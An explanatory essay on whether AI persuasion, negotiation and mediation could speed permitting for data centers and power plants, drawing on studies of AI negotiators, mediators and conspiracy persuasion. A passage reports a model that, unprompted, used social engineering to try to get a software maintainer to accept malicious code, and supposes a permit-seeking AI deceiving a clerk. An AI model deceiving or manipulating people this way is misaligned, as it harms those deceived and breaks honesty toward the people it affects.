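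A single official with the power to waive a rule can sometimes save more time than a whole council. For the gas-fired plant that needed an air permit, a regulator who accepted existing data from a nearby monitor could cut the legal minimum from 425 days to 60, so a good argument about the quality of that data might save a year. Persuasion is also riskiest when one official decides, because no colleague has to be convinced too. The courts are the main safeguard, but they may not rule until the plant is running.

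### Finding a deal instead of changing minds

If a developer can offer terms that make a data center good for its neighbors, it doesn't have to persuade them that it already is. For example, a quieter cooling system might cost $6 million, save the company $48 million by avoiding a six-month dispute, and remove the neighbors' main objection without changing anyone's mind about noise. The $6 million is made up; the $48 million assumes that delay costs $8 million a month, as it would for the average disputed data center in the earlier example. People often miss such deals because they don't know what the other side cares about or are too angry to ask.

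AI systems have done well at this kind of bargaining. In 2021, Walmart let software from the company Pactum negotiate with 89 suppliers of goods such as shopping carts. The software offered trades, such as longer notice before Walmart could end a contract in return for later payment. It reached agreement with 64 percent of the suppliers, in an average of 11 days, according to a 2022 account in Harvard Business Review. This is better evidence than a survey because the contracts were real. But the suppliers already did business with Walmart and wanted to keep it as a customer, unlike most people who oppose a power line.

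Cicero, an AI system from Meta, showed in 2022 that software could bargain with several people at once. It played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances through private messages. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than one game. But a Diplomacy player can win by betraying an ally at the right moment, while a developer that betrayed one town would have trouble getting the next to agree to a project.

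In a larger study, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT asked people around the world to write instructions for AI negotiators and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm negotiators did better overall, partly because they reached more agreements, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of the gains. A company in a hurry would therefore probably do better with a warm one, even at a somewhat worse price.

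Mediation is closer to what a divided town needs. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine and described it in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on a public question, and the system drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support. The members criticized the draft, and the system revised it. In the study of more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. But the groups only had to endorse a statement. If they had been choosing a street for trucks to use, its residents would still have had to put up with the traffic.

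Bargaining also has a mathematical limit that better negotiators can't remove. Suppose a landowner's lowest acceptable price and a developer's highest price are each equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and each side knows only its own figure. Half the time, the developer's figure is higher and a sale would benefit both. But the owner gains by overstating their figure, and the developer by understating theirs.

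In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in such cases no voluntary procedure can achieve every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. With the best procedure in this example, the two sides agree only when the developer's figure is at least $250,000 above the owner's. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile deals but lose only 16 percent of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the least valuable.

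The proof assumes that both sides bargain perfectly, so a superhuman negotiator could do better only by finding out what the deal is really worth to the other side, perhaps from small clues in how the person writes. Landowners who knew this would have their own AI system negotiate for them. The limit also matters less when a site is worth far more to the developer than to its owner, as is often true of large projects. A worthwhile deal then almost certainly exists, and the time goes into arguing over how to divide the gain.

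### Agreement through deception or threats

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation deceives them to avoid that examination. Someone in a hurry might prefer manipulation, particularly when the facts favor their opponents.

People aren't good at noticing false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether participants felt their partner had lied. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could move belief substantially in either direction. Telling a model to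 use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

An honest persuader is strongest when the dispute is about facts and the facts are on its side. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this. AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points when the model supplied only facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade. They were much less effective when the model had to persuade without evidence. A resident who wrongly believes that a data center will drain the local well might change her mind after learning how its cooling works, but a resident who just wants to keep the view of the fields has made no factual mistake for the AI to correct.

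Agreement obtained by lying is also less secure. Under federal rules, a regulator can end a water discharge permit if the applicant misrepresented relevant facts, and courts can set aside contracts that people signed because of fraud or threats. A company that expects to run a plant for 30 years has good reason to worry about that. An AI system or a person that needed the plant for only a few months would have much less reason. With construction ten times faster, the plant in the invented project would be finished 2.4 months after the permit, probably before anyone had uncovered the lie.

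AI systems have already tried to deceive people to get something done. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a case from the summer of 2026. Without being told to, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering, meaning tricks that exploit people's trust, to try to get the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. An AI system seeking a permit could try similar tricks on an overworked clerk.

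### Distrust and opponents with their own AI

People may refuse to be persuaded once they know a machine is trying. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting that people in the United States and Britain saw outreach as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom when it aimed to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short lesson also offers some protection.

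But distrust of AI doesn't always protect people from being persuaded by it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that people were also more open to the opposing side when they believed the message came from AI. Neither set of experiments tested persuasion by a company that wanted to build something next to participants' homes.

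Opponents will have AI systems too. A resident who gets a convincing message from a developer can ask her own assistant what is wrong with it. If both sides' systems are equally good, their effects may largely cancel out, leaving the project with the legal default when there is no agreement, which is often no permit. Two systems that shared the evidence could still save time. They might establish within a day that the town would never accept the site, and the developer could apply elsewhere instead of spending a year finding out.

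An assistant that people trust with their health and finances might also strongly influence how they vote on a rezoning. The company that controls it could then have more influence over the result than the rezoning's supporters or opponents. Velez and colleagues found that a covert chatbot had a small effect over eight weeks, which is reassuring, but people may rely on an assistant for years.

AI also makes it much easier to object. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, proposed blocking data centers that lack their communities' support. His campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, although he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI," according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. In 2025, the Guardian reported that a British service called Objector checks a planning application for weaknesses and drafts an objection for £45.

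Agencies have to answer each significant point rather than each letter, so a million copies of one argument take little more effort than one. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. Many repeated the same text, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A good AI system could slow an agency more by finding fifty real flaws that no human opponent would have noticed. If answering them doubled the invented project's dispute time, the fast version would take 33.6 months instead of 27.6, though the project might be safer as a result. The developer could also run the same search before applying and fix most of the flaws itself.

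### Duties that persuasion can't remove

Some officials must take time to decide because the law requires them to consider the evidence personally. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) for officials who decide cases after a formal hearing, writing that "the one who decides must hear." If an official approved a project within a minute of receiving a perfect AI-written application, opponents would have a strong argument in court that the official had not considered the evidence. Software could summarize the evidence, but courts have barely begun to decide how much of the reading an official may leave to it.

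Legislatures could change these duties, as they can change waiting periods, and voters could elect people who promise to. That might make sense for small, routine permits. For a large plant, the delay gives other people a chance to find mistakes, which matters more if officials face a persuader nobody can out-argue.

Companies would also be responsible for what their persuader promised. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements. A developer's lawyers would probably limit a persuader to statements they had approved, which would make it less flexible than the systems in the experiments.

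Accepting liability can also help a persuader. A town has little reason to believe a chatbot's assurance that electricity bills won't rise, but more reason to believe a signed guarantee that the company will pay any increase. AI could draft a guarantee for each household's worry and calculate what it would cost, so people who still distrusted the company could rely on the contract.

The company can also end disputes by settling lawsuits and compensating neighbors, though it can't buy votes. If this avoided six months of delay, the company could pay up to $48 million and still come out ahead. But such payments also attract more claims. If AI drafts an objection for $60 and the company pays $20,000 to have it withdrawn, many people will file objections to get the money.

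A buyout therefore works best when the law limits who can hold up the project. The 2026 permitting act does this for lawsuits over environmental reviews by letting people sue only over issues they raised in their own comments. The list of possible plaintiffs would be fixed once the comment period closed, so a company could make them all an offer that day. But they would know how much a month of delay costs the company, and their AI systems could advise them to wait.
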